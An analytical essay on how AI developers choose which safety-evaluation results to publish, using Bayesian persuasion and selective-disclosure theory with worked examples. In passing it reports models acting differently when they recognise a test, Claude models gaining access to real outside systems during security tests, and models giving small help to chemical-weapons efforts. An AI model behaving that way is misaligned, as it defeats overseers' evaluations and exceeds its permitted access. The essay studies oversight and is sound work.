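# Curated Evaluation Results in AI Safety Reports: Reader Trust and Rules for Disclosing Selection

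## How evaluation results reach readers of AI safety reports

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and harmful tendencies, but usually publish only some of the results. These tests are called evaluations, and a safety report is any document in which a developer presents evidence about a model's risks. Outside readers therefore judge the model on a sample chosen by an interested party, like a doctor reading a drug maker's brochure. Economists have studied this situation through theoretical models and experiments with people, though almost always using evidence other than AI tests.

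### Types of safety report and their readers

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry, lists the usual targets of evaluations as capabilities, alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and safeguards. A capability test may check whether access to the model raises a malicious actor's chance of success, an example from CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, a primer by a Georgetown University research centre. Other tests measure propensity, meaning whether the model does the right thing when given some request. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the newer one scored higher on tests somebody had to design.

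Most results reach the public in system cards, which developers publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions), hallucinations, mental-health conversations and deception of users. Risk reports have a wider scope. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), assesses all the company's models, including those that only its staff use, along with its safeguards, and gives each threat an overall rating. Anthropic expects to publish a new risk report every three to six months.

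A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says the conclusion must be about an outcome ("the system is safe enough"), not a procedure, such as having tested with the best methods. The form comes from older industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to British nuclear power in 1965. Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the ability to do severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or meant it only as research.

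AI safety reports have several kinds of readers. Regulators and lawmakers want to know what to permit, and the law now requires some of the reporting. Customers want to know how to use a product, and one developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promises them documentation with "a summary of evaluation results". OpenAI also published evaluation details when it released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed these details as the information people need to use such a system well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes researchers at AI companies who study competitors' system cards and risk reports to learn how they handle alignment training or monitoring. Investors may learn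 about the reports through the news. On the day Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026), a brokerage's news feed carried Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Most of the public presumably sees only a headline or nothing at all.

### From test to headline

One result from early 2026 shows how a finding can reach readers through the news. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 put the overall risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible". It also included results from new Anthropic evaluations in which Claude operates a computer through its graphical interface. In these, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse", and in some instances knowingly supported, "in small ways", efforts toward chemical weapons. The Indian broadcaster NDTV then ran a story titled *Anthropic's Sabotage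 Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. According to the AI-generated summary on its page, the model had "assisted in chemical weapon development". The words "in small ways" appeared only in a quotation in the story itself.

Before an evaluation result reaches readers of a safety report, people have chosen which tests to run, which runs and model versions to count, which results to publish, and which published results to feature prominently.

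Developers choose which tests to run before they have any results to hide. If Anthropic had tested for misuse only in ordinary chat, it might not have found the weakness in computer use. Developers also make very different choices. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards and found that some report dozens of quantitative tests and others a handful. Even when two companies report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. These differences need not be meant to mislead. Companies often write new tests because the old ones no longer capture the risks they care about.

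A single test can also yield many scores, depending on the tools, the budget and the software around the model, so OpenAI asks evaluators to state all of these with the result. Scores also vary by chance. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, ISED gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, the range to expect from other sets of similar questions. A developer free to choose which of several repeated runs to publish could shift the score by several points without changing the model. A developer could also select among results from different versions of the model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, includes the questions of whether anyone ran the evaluation on earlier versions without reporting it and whether the published results came from the released model.

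Even an honest count of incidents depends on which transcripts the developer searches. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. While the count was still three, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation those transcripts covered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar or worse severity.

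A result can go entirely unpublished, which *Evaluation Cards* lists as the "file-drawer" risk. The wording of a report may not show how many results were left out. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms an earlier model on almost all cyber evaluations "we report in this system card", and a reader cannot tell from that sentence whether there were others. Sometimes a report includes only part of a finding. In the system card for the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reads the card as giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the resulting change in the model's behaviour.

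Developers and journalists highlight results in several stages. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* runs to about a hundred pages, and a table near the front summarizes them in four ratings. A launch announcement adds another layer of highlighting on top of the system card. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with software migrations, the physics of black holes and a formalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and safety is one of several headings further down. Journalists then make their own selection, which may not flatter the developer, as the chemical weapons story shows.

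### Reasons for selecting

Hardly anyone could read every safety report in full. The system cards that Campsie and colleagues collected average about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* runs to 186 pages even with some material redacted, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Most people can use only a curated summary, which contains results the developer has chosen from a larger set.

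Some details are also dangerous to publish. ISED advises evaluators to keep weapons-related question sets and working jailbreak methods from the public, while sharing more with governments and with the developers who have to fix the problem. It also advises withholding part of any test set, because published questions end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. However, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that full transcripts would help outside evaluators spot incorrect methods or misleading results, though they might also reveal hazardous information.

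Companies also withhold trade secrets. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what Anthropic considers too commercially sensitive to publish. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would redact commercial information only where the public benefit of disclosure did not justify the exposure, a judgment the company makes itself.

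These reasons are legitimate, but they mostly justify withholding a test's contents, such as its questions, prompts and methods. They seldom require a developer to conceal that it ran a test, or how many it ran. There are exceptions, since news that a model does well on a particular weapons task could itself help someone who wants to do harm. But a developer could often disclose the selection while withholding the hazardous parts. It could tell readers the number of evaluations or the selection rule, which is the procedure that determines what appears, such as "all", "three at random" or "the best three".

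The incentive to look safe operates at the same four points, and outsiders can rarely distinguish it from the good reasons. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers have reason to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. It also discusses "safetywashing", in which an organisation reports metrics that create an appearance of safety without improving actual safety. All of this can happen without intent. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case name confirmation bias, alongside conflicted incentives, as a hazard for developers who write their own safety cases.

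Some of the pressure, though, favors alarming results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against treating either company safety reports or academic papers on attacks as an unbiased census, and notes that a novel successful attack makes a more attractive paper than a failed one. Developers also publish unwelcome findings. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the results of its standard safety tests as mixed and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from its earlier rating of very low.

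A developer hides a result more completely by leaving it out than by playing it down, because one patient reader can still find a result on page 120 and tell others. Most coverage of Anthropic's August report led on the misalignment rating, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* took its headline from a disclosure deep in the document. Anthropic redacted another incident in full, so no one could learn what happened by reading the report. Someone who reads only the summary, however, cannot tell the two cases apart.

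### What one result should do to a reader's belief

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The prior is the probability that a reader gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. For the claim that a model is safe, and a test that it passes, the rule is:

P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

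Suppose a reader thinks a model is 50% likely to be safe, and that a safe model passes the test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. After a pass, the probability that it is safe rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. It rises only because the pass rates differ, so if an unsafe model passed as often as a safe one, the reader should stay at 50%. The blogger nostalgebraist had this worry about the system card for Claude 4. If a company released a deceptive model, wrongly believing that it had checked enough, nostalgebraist asked, "Wouldn't its 'system card' look a whole lot like this document?"

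If the developer instead runs the test twice and prints the better result, a safe model passes at least once 99% of the time and an unsafe one 51% of the time, assuming the runs are independent. A sophisticated reader applies Bayes' rule to both the result and the way the developer selected it, and so puts the probability that the model is safe at only 66%. A naive reader treats the result as if nobody had selected it, and still answers 75%. This mistake is called selection neglect, and it comes in degrees, since a reader may allow for only some of the selection.

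Over-trust means believing a safety claim more strongly than a sophisticated reader of the same report would. In the example, the difference is nine percentage points. High trust is not necessarily over-trust, since a reader who began at 95%, perhaps because the model's predecessors had behaved well, should end at about 97% even after allowing for the second run. A reader who says 66% has also reasoned correctly from the report, even if the model later turns out to be unsafe. A reader who ignores the printed pass and stays at 50% trusts the report too little.

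Readers seldom know the selection rule, so sophisticated readers have to guess it. A reader who thinks it equally likely that the developer ran the test once, or ran it twice and kept the better result, should settle on 70%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on these reports, made such a guess explicit in *Anthropic Risk Report*, judging the August report moderately good news "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Disclosing the selection would replace the guess with a fact. In the example, a sophisticated reader would move from 70% to 75% after learning that there was one run, or to 66% after learning that there were two. A naive reader would stay at 75% in both cases, unless the disclosure led them to discount the result somewhat.

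The remaining questions are whether real people over-trust selected results and whether disclosing the selection changes how they update their beliefs. No experiment appears to have tested either question with readers of AI safety reports, so the evidence has to come from theory, experiments with other kinds of reports, and the record of AI reporting.

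## What Bayesian persuasion predicts when readers know how a report is made

A developer that publishes its selection rule along with its results can still sway readers, even if they all understand the rule, because it chose the rule. Economists study this situation as Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender commits in advance to a known way of generating information in order to influence a rational receiver. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the theory with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to rule correctly. The release example below uses the same numbers, with an AI developer in place of the prosecutor. Nearly all the results in this section are theorems about idealized players.

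### The release example

Bayesian persuasion starts from a state of the world that neither the developer nor the reader knows. Here the state is whether an AI model is safe, and both give it a 0.3 chance of being safe. The reader, say a regulator, must accept or refuse the model's release. She thinks that accepting an unsafe model is as bad as refusing a safe one, so she accepts if she puts the probability of safety at 0.5 or more. The developer wants her to accept whether or not the model is safe.

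The developer moves first by choosing a test, which Kamenica and Gentzkow call a signal. A signal is a set of possible results, with a probability for each result in each state. The regulator sees which test the developer chose, the developer runs it and truthfully reports the result, and the regulator updates her belief by Bayes' rule and decides. The important assumption is commitment, which means the developer makes a binding and observable promise to follow the stated procedure and can't change or hide the result once it is in.

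With no report at all, the regulator stays at 0.3 and always refuses. With a test that perfectly separates safe models from unsafe ones, she accepts 30% of the time. The developer can do better with a worse test:

P("clear" | safe) = 1

P("clear" | unsafe) = 3/7

"Clear" then appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and a model with a clear result is safe with probability 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough for the regulator to accept. She knows that 70% of such models are unsafe overall and that the developer picked the test to win acceptance as often as possible, but she still accepts 60% of the time. The developer achieves this without lying, by choosing a test that every safe model and three in seven unsafe ones pass.

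No other test would serve the developer better. If some safe models failed, the developer could pass them instead, which would make "clear" more common and more convincing. If the regulator put the probability that a model is safe at 0.6 after seeing "clear", the developer could pass a few more unsafe models and she would still accept. So under the best rule, the regulator refuses only when she is certain the model is unsafe, and she is indifferent between accepting and refusing when she accepts.

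### Finding the best rule in general

Bayes' rule restricts the sender only by requiring that the reader's possible posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this Bayes plausibility, and in the release example it holds because 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. They also prove that every distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior is produced by some test. The developer can therefore look for the distribution that benefits it most before working out which test produces it.

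Write μ for the reader's probability that the AI model is safe, and v̂(μ) for the developer's payoff when she holds that belief. In the release example v̂(μ) is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards, so its graph is a single step. By mixing two beliefs, the developer can reach any point on the straight line between the corresponding points of the graph. The highest payoff available at each prior is the concave closure:

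V(μ) = sup { z : (μ, z) ∈ co(v̂) }

Here co(v̂) is the convex hull of the graph, the set of points that such mixtures can reach. V is like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. For the step, the string rises in a straight line from 0 to the corner at 0.5 and is flat after that, so V(μ) = 2μ up to 0.5 and 1 beyond it. At the prior of 0.3, V is 0.6. The developer gains from persuasion wherever V lies above v̂. Here, that is every prior between 0 and 0.5.

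The two ends of the line also determine the test. The line over 0.3 runs from a belief of 0 to a belief of 0.5. For these beliefs to average 0.3, the first must occur 40% of the time and the second 60%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an unsafe model gets "clear" is then (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 0.7, or 3/7.

The shape of v̂ determines how much a developer would want to reveal. If the developer's payoff rose smoothly and ever more steeply with trust (a convex curve), it would do best to disclose everything, whereas if the payoff rose ever more slowly (a concave curve), it would prefer to disclose nothing. Sharp thresholds for acceptance make a partly informative report attractive.

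### Correct beliefs and useless reports

A sophisticated reader who sees "clear" in this report correctly puts the probability that the model is safe at 0.5, since half of the models with that result are safe. But she gains nothing from reading the report. Without it, she refuses every model and is right 70% of the time. With it, she accepts all the safe models (30% of the total), refuses some unsafe ones (40%) and wrongly accepts the rest (30%), so she is still right 70% of the time.

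| Arrangement | How often the developer wins acceptance | How often the reader decides correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0% | 70% |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 100% |
| Best known rule, sophisticated reader | 60% | 70% |
| "Clear" every time, literal reader | 100% | 30% |

A reader who treats "clear" literally, as proof of safety, over-trusts the report by 50 percentage points. This doesn't change her decision in the release example, since a sophisticated reader would accept too. It would matter to a hospital that read the report in the same way but needed to be 90% sure before using the system, because the hospital would go ahead when the report justified only 50% confidence. If the developer knew that its readers took "clear" literally, it would have no reason to use a test that any system could fail. It would report "clear" every time, as in the last row of the table.

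Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who can commit does at least as well as under any other form of communication. So no method of selecting results could win acceptance from sophisticated readers with a prior of 0.3 more than 60% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest using the theory to diagnose limited rationality, which may be the cause if persuasion systematically harms its audience.

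Disclosing the rule to sophisticated readers removes any systematic error that came from guessing it wrongly. It doesn't make the report more informative, because a developer can openly follow a rule that produces reports of no use to the reader. To improve decisions, a regulator would have to influence the rule itself, for example by asking for a test that fewer unsafe models pass, or add evidence of her own. In the release example, even a weak independent test would improve her decisions, because a "clear" report leaves her exactly undecided.

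### What commitment is worth to the developer

Disclosing the rule can even help the developer if it makes the developer's promise to follow it believable. One can see how much it helps by varying the strength of the promise, as *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) does. In its framework, the sender announces a rule but is bound by it only with probability ρ. Otherwise, the sender learns the state and privately chooses what to report.

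Suppose first that outsiders can't verify what the developer says. If ρ = 0, every developer would say "clear", so the report would carry no information and the regulator would always refuse. If ρ = 1, the developer gets its 60% approval rate. In between, it has to announce a stricter rule to make up for the chance that it will revise the report. At ρ = 0.8, it can announce that only two in seven unsafe models will get "clear". Its revisions in the other 20% of cases raise the share that actually get "clear" to 3/7 (0.8 × 2/7 + 0.2). If ρ is below 4/7, no announced rule can persuade the regulator, because revisions alone would give "clear" to more than 3/7 of unsafe models.

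The result is different if developers can prove what they say but may stay silent. Without commitment, a developer with a safe model would prove it, so readers would take silence as bad news. This is called unravelling, and it leads to full disclosure, with acceptance 30% of the time. With full commitment, the developer can promise in advance to be vague in the right proportions, which brings acceptance back to 60%. Greater commitment should therefore give readers more information when claims are unverifiable and less when they are verifiable. Fréchette and colleagues found that people playing this game in a laboratory changed their behaviour in both predicted directions.

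A law requiring developers to publish and follow a reporting rule could thus have very different effects depending on what else outsiders can check. If they can check nothing else, the law would give a developer's statements some meaning. But if a safe developer could have proved its safety anyway, it might no longer need to under the law.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender who can conceal results gets the same outcomes as one committed to disclosing them all, as long as the receiver knows which test took place and can verify any claim the sender makes. Their clearest real example is medicine, where major journals consider a randomized trial only if researchers registered it before enrolling patients. In theory, a public register of planned AI evaluations could support commitment in the same way, even without a duty to publish every result.

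### Private tests after a public one

A register of tests helps only if it covers all of them. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who commits to one public experiment but can then run more in private and show only the outcomes it likes. The paper's example is drug companies, which register the trials needed for approval but may run later ones without registering them. An AI developer would be in the same position if it published a promised evaluation and then added other results only when they were favourable.

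In their main example, the receiver has three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. If the sender is a developer and the receiver a regulator, these could be refusal, restricted release and full release. The regulator refuses if the probability that the model is safe is below 1/3, allows full release if it is above 2/3, and allows restricted release in between. The prior probability of safety is still 0.3. If the developer could promise to run no further tests, its best public test would pass every safe model and six in seven unsafe ones. The result would be "clear" 90% of the time and would raise the regulator's probability of safety to 1/3, just enough for restricted release. The developer's average payoff would be 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, compared with 0.9 under full disclosure.

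Suppose the public result is "clear", and the developer can now run a private test that settles whether the AI model is safe. If the developer had to publish the outcome, it wouldn't run the test, because a one-in-three chance of 3 and a two-in-three chance of 0 average 1, and it already has 2. If it could withhold a bad outcome, it would run the test, because it would get 3 when the model is safe and keep its 2 when the model is unsafe, for an average of 7/3.

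Dai and colleagues call a belief non-credible if, in some state the reader still thinks possible, the sender would do better by revealing that state than by leaving the belief unchanged. In the three-action example, every belief strictly between 0 and 2/3 is non-credible, because a developer with a safe model would prove it to get full release. A belief of 0 is credible because there is no good news to reveal. Any belief of 2/3 or above is also credible, because the developer already gets full release.

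The regulator will anticipate this problem. Suppose half of all developers can run one extra test. If the public test comes back "clear" and the developer discloses nothing more, she reasons that a safe developer with an extra test would have shown it to her. Her probability of safety drops from 1/3 to 1/5, so the "clear" result no longer persuades her and she refuses, even if this developer had no way to test again.

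In an August 2026 revision, Dai and colleagues give a formula for the sender's loss in cases like this one. With the numbers above, the developer's highest equilibrium payoff falls from 1.8 to 1.575, a quarter of the way to the full-disclosure payoff. (In an equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing its strategy, given its beliefs.) The developer can reach 1.575, for example, with a harder public test that about 54% of unsafe models pass, instead of 86%. Developers who can test again do so. A second favourable result raises the regulator's belief that the model is safe to 2/3, and she allows full release, while silence leaves her belief at 1/3. She is better off than with no report, because at 2/3 she has a real reason to allow release. In this example, the regulator's suspicion lowers the developer's payoff and gets her better evidence.

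All of this depends on the regulator not knowing how many extra tests the developer could have run. If she knew that the limit was five, the developer could run five uninformative tests and publish them all to prove that it had hidden nothing. It would then get its full 1.8 in every equilibrium. A verified count of the tests actually run would presumably have the same effect, because the regulator could see whether any results were missing. Disclosing the number of evaluations may therefore not help readers. In this example, it would restore the developer's credibility, but also the public test that left the regulator no better off.

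Readers' uncertainty about the number of extra tests has to be fairly large to hurt the sender. Dai and colleagues prove that if readers are nearly sure of the number, some equilibrium gives the sender nearly its full commitment payoff. But if readers think many different numbers are reasonably likely, and the best public test leads to a non-credible belief, the sender can fall short of that payoff in every equilibrium. The theory often allows several outcomes. For example, when the number of extra tests has no upper limit, there is always an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything at the outset.

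This problem doesn't arise in the two-action release example. After a "clear" result, the developer already has acceptance, its best possible outcome. After a failure, the model is certainly unsafe, so no private test could produce good news. Both beliefs are therefore credible, and some equilibrium gives the developer its 60% regardless of what readers suspect about hidden tests. Reports on AI models are probably closer to the three-action example. Developers can release a model to only some customers, and a risk rating can be "low" or "very low", so developers often have a better outcome left to aim for.

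### When every test is private

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) also removes the public test. The sender runs an unknown number of tests in private and chooses which outcomes to show, but can't forge them. It can often still do as well as it would with full commitment. In the simplest case, it repeats one test as many times as it can and shows the best outcome. It picks a test demanding enough that this outcome still convinces readers who allow for the repeats.

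In their example, a buyer starts out 50% confident in a product and adopts it at 75%. Suppose that after each test the seller has an even chance of being able to run another, for an average of two tests. A sophisticated buyer allows for selective reporting, so a favourable result must justify 83% confidence at face value to bring that buyer to 75%. The seller therefore has to use stronger evidence, and a naive buyer, who takes the same result at face value, ends up eight points too confident.

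The result holds only if the sender is certain, or nearly certain, to have at least one test. A sender with no tests has to stay silent, so a sender with tests can also stay silent and be mistaken for one without. In the two-action release example, where the developer's best rule never leads to refusal of a safe model, the developer cannot reach the full 60% if there is any chance that it had no test to run.

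Arieli and Stewart seem to contradict Dai and colleagues, largely because the two papers differ on what a reader may believe after seeing unexpected evidence. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem allows her to respond with any belief, even if the evidence proves the product good, and this deters the sender from showing it. Dai and colleagues require her to accept proof. In a revision dated November 2026, Arieli and Stewart impose a similar requirement and find that their result still holds under a certain condition. When the sender's payoff depends only on the reader's action, this condition amounts to having no non-credible beliefs. The stricter requirement seems to describe safety reports better, since a regulator would hardly ignore conclusive proof of safety just because she hadn't expected it.

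### Assumptions that fit AI reports poorly

Bayesian persuasion assumes that readers know the rule that determines what a report shows. Readers of AI safety reports seldom know it, and this is the largest gap between the theory and AI reporting. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) drops the assumption and has the receiver infer the sender's scheme. The sender then has to balance hiding information against being predictable enough for the receiver to learn the scheme. Readers of AI reports have few examples to learn from, and developers change their tests from one model to the next.

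A weaker kind of commitment might be more realistic. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) suppose that outsiders can check only how often the sender uses each message. A rule is then credible if the sender couldn't profit by swapping messages while keeping the same frequencies. Every rule passes this test when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, as in the release example. But checking frequencies takes a long run of comparable reports. And if a developer would suffer from releasing a dangerous model, its payoff does depend on the state, which can make credibility much harder to achieve. Lin and Liu show that in a market for lemons, where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't, a seller can't credibly disclose anything useful.

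The examples also assume tests that can settle whether a model is safe, which no AI evaluation can do. Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid this problem by redefining the state as the result of the most informative test available. The mathematics still holds, but "safe" then means only "would pass the best test we have", and a reader who forgets this will over-trust even a fully honest report. Developers also have less reason to test in private when tests are weaker. If no result could raise the regulator's belief that the model is safe from 1/3 to 2/3, a developer whose release is restricted would gain nothing by looking for one.

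Both papers on private tests assume that outcomes are independent once the state is fixed, but evaluations of one AI model may all miss the same problem. For example, a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could pass ten tests as easily as one. Readers who treated those ten passes as independent would become far too confident in the model's safety, even if the developer had shown them every result.

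Readers also have different priors. The 3/7 test that takes one reader from 30% to 50% takes a sceptic from 10% to only 21%. Their thresholds differ too, which can help them. Suppose half the readers in the release example need 0.5, the other half need 0.75, and all see the same report. The developer now does best by satisfying the stricter half, with a test that only one in seven unsafe models passes. The result is "clear" 40% of the time, and every reader accepts it. The lenient readers now decide correctly 90% of the time, whereas they gained nothing when the developer wrote for them alone.

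Nearly all of these results assume sophisticated readers. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) is an exception. It works out the best policy for an algorithm that highlights some features of a case, both for naive readers and for sophisticated ones. The distinction matters for disclosure because a developer whose readers are mostly naive could publish its selection rule in full and lose very little influence over them.

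## What the best results from a larger set can tell a reader

Suppose a developer can't forge its evaluation results but can choose which ones to show, and has made no promise about how it will report them. How much a sophisticated reader can learn from the report depends largely on whether she knows how many results the developer had to choose from. The evidence for this comes from economic theorems and worked examples with invented pass rates, not from observing readers of AI reports.

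### Unravelling and where it stops

Suppose a developer has run one test, scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Readers know that it ran the test, and the developer wants them to expect as high a score as possible. If readers drew no conclusion from silence, they would expect a silent developer to have scored 50. Every developer with a score above 50 would then publish, so only those with scores below 50 would stay silent, and their average would be 25. Once readers expect 25, developers with scores between 25 and 50 also gain by publishing. This continues until every developer with a score above zero gains by publishing.

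This is called unravelling, and Grossman and Milgrom described it in separate papers in 1981. It implies that readers' suspicion can lead to disclosure even without a law requiring it.

The argument fails if readers don't know whether the developer has a result. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, traces this point to Dye (1985), whose sender may or may not hold a single piece of evidence. Suppose a share p of developers ran the test and the rest did not. A developer with a poor score can now stay silent and pass for one that never ran the test. It publishes only if its score is above a cut-off t, which must equal the average score that readers expect behind silence:

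t = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × (t/100)]

If half the developers ran the test, t is about 41. If 90% did, t is about 24, so almost a quarter of the existing results still stay hidden. Sophisticated readers are right on average, because silent developers' models would in fact average 41 or 24. But these readers overestimate the models of developers that hide bad scores and underestimate the models of developers that never ran the test, which would average 50.

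A reader is in the same position when a system card doesn't mention a test. The developer may have left out a bad result or never run the test.

### Three passes, but out of how many?

Most safety reports show some results, which the reader has to interpret. Suppose a safe model passes each evaluation independently with probability 0.9, and an unsafe model with probability 0.6. The reader initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the model being safe. The report has room for three results, the developer always shows its best three, and all three are passes.

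If the developer ran only three tests, a safe model would produce this report with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and an unsafe one with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours safety, is 0.729/0.216 = 3.38. With a prior of 0.5, the posterior probability that the model is safe is 3.38/(3.38 + 1) = 0.77.

If the developer ran ten tests, it would publish the same report whenever the model passed at least three. A safe model almost always passes that many, and an unsafe one does so with probability 0.988. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.01, and the reader's probability that the model is safe should stay at 0.50.

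If the reader thinks three tests and ten tests equally likely, the report has probability 0.864 for a safe model and 0.602 for an unsafe one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.44, and the posterior probability that the model is safe is 0.59. This is lower than 0.64, the midpoint between the posteriors for three tests (0.77) and ten tests (0.50), because three passes are also evidence about the number of tests. Ten tests nearly always yield at least three passes, whereas three tests yield three passes less than half the time, so the reader should now think it 68% likely that there were ten.

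Finally, suppose the developer prints all ten results and seven are passes. Each pass multiplies the odds of safety by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, which is a larger change because safe models seldom fail. Seven passes and three failures give a likelihood ratio of 0.27 and a posterior of 0.21.

| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio | Sophisticated reader | Naive reader | Average if half are naive |
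|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes, only three tests run | 3.38 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Three passes, the best three of ten | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Three passes, three or ten tests equally likely | 1.44 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| All ten results, seven of them passes | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A naive reader who sees three passes always reaches 0.77, so she over-trusts by 0.27 if they are the best three of ten. The averages in the last column can mislead, since no reader in the second row believes 0.64. If customers need to be 75% sure before they buy, only the naive half will buy.

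If a developer discloses that the three results shown are the best of ten, sophisticated readers lower their belief from 0.59 to 0.50, and naive readers don't change theirs. Printing the other seven results brings both groups to the same belief, which is 0.21 for this model. For a model with nine passes, it would rise to 0.91, so developers with good models also lose when the report has room for only three results.

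Unravelling would return if the limit of three were lifted and readers knew that the developer had ten results. A reader who saw only three and took the other seven for failures would put the probability of safety at about 1 in 5,000, so nearly any developer would rather print more.

### When picking the best results helps the reader

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) analyses the general case, in which a sender has N results and can show at most K of them, perhaps because space or the reader's attention is limited. The reader knows both numbers. There is always an equilibrium in which the sender shows its K best results. In that equilibrium, raising K with N fixed gives the reader more information. If each result can take only finitely many values, raising N with K fixed eventually leaves the reader with no information, because with enough tests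 even a terrible model will produce K results with the best possible value.

However, the best result can become more informative as the set grows, before its information falls towards zero. Suppose a safe model passes a harder test half the time and an unsafe one only a tenth of the time. The reader initially gives the model a 0.5 probability of being safe, sees one result, and accepts the model if that result is a pass. With a single test, she decides correctly 70% of the time. If the developer shows the best of three results, she is right 80% of the time. With the best of ten, this falls to 67%, and with the best of fifty, it is barely above 50%.

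Farina and colleagues attribute this pattern to two opposing effects. Extra attempts give an unsafe model more chances to pass, which makes a pass less convincing. They also make a failure more informative, because a developer that can't find one pass in three tries probably has an unsafe model. On the hard test, the second effect is stronger at first. On the easier test from the ten-evaluation example, selection immediately lowers the reader's accuracy, from 65% with one result to 57.5% with the better of two.

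The set-up they later tested in the laboratory behaves like the hard test. The best of its four possible results turns up 45% of the time in the good state and 10% of the time in the bad one. They measure information by the correlation between the true state and the reader's response. In theory this correlation is 0.70 when the reader sees all three available results, 0.85 when she sees the best three of ten, and 0.24 when she sees the best three of fifty. In the earlier example the best three of ten gave the reader almost no information, so the difficulty of the tests matters as much as the number of results hidden.

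Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, asked how much freedom an informed party should have in choosing what to reveal. They found that, under certain circumstances, rules limiting that freedom make disclosures more informative and improve decisions. Their model covers the simplest case, in which the sender shows one result that is either good or bad.

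Selection can be better for the reader when results are scores with no upper limit. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares random data with the highest results from a larger set. In the basic case, each score is the true quality plus random noise, and the reader knows that she is seeing the best of k scores, so she can subtract the average inflation. How well she can judge quality then depends on whether the best score varies more or less than a random one.

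When noise is normally distributed, the best of ten scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations too high, so a reader who doesn't know about the selection overestimates by that much on average. But the best score's own standard deviation is only 0.59 times that of a single score, so a reader who knows about the selection gets a more precise measurement than she would from one random run. With exponential noise, which has a thicker upper tail, the best of ten varies about 1.24 times as much as a single score, so even a reader who knows about the selection gets a less precise measurement.

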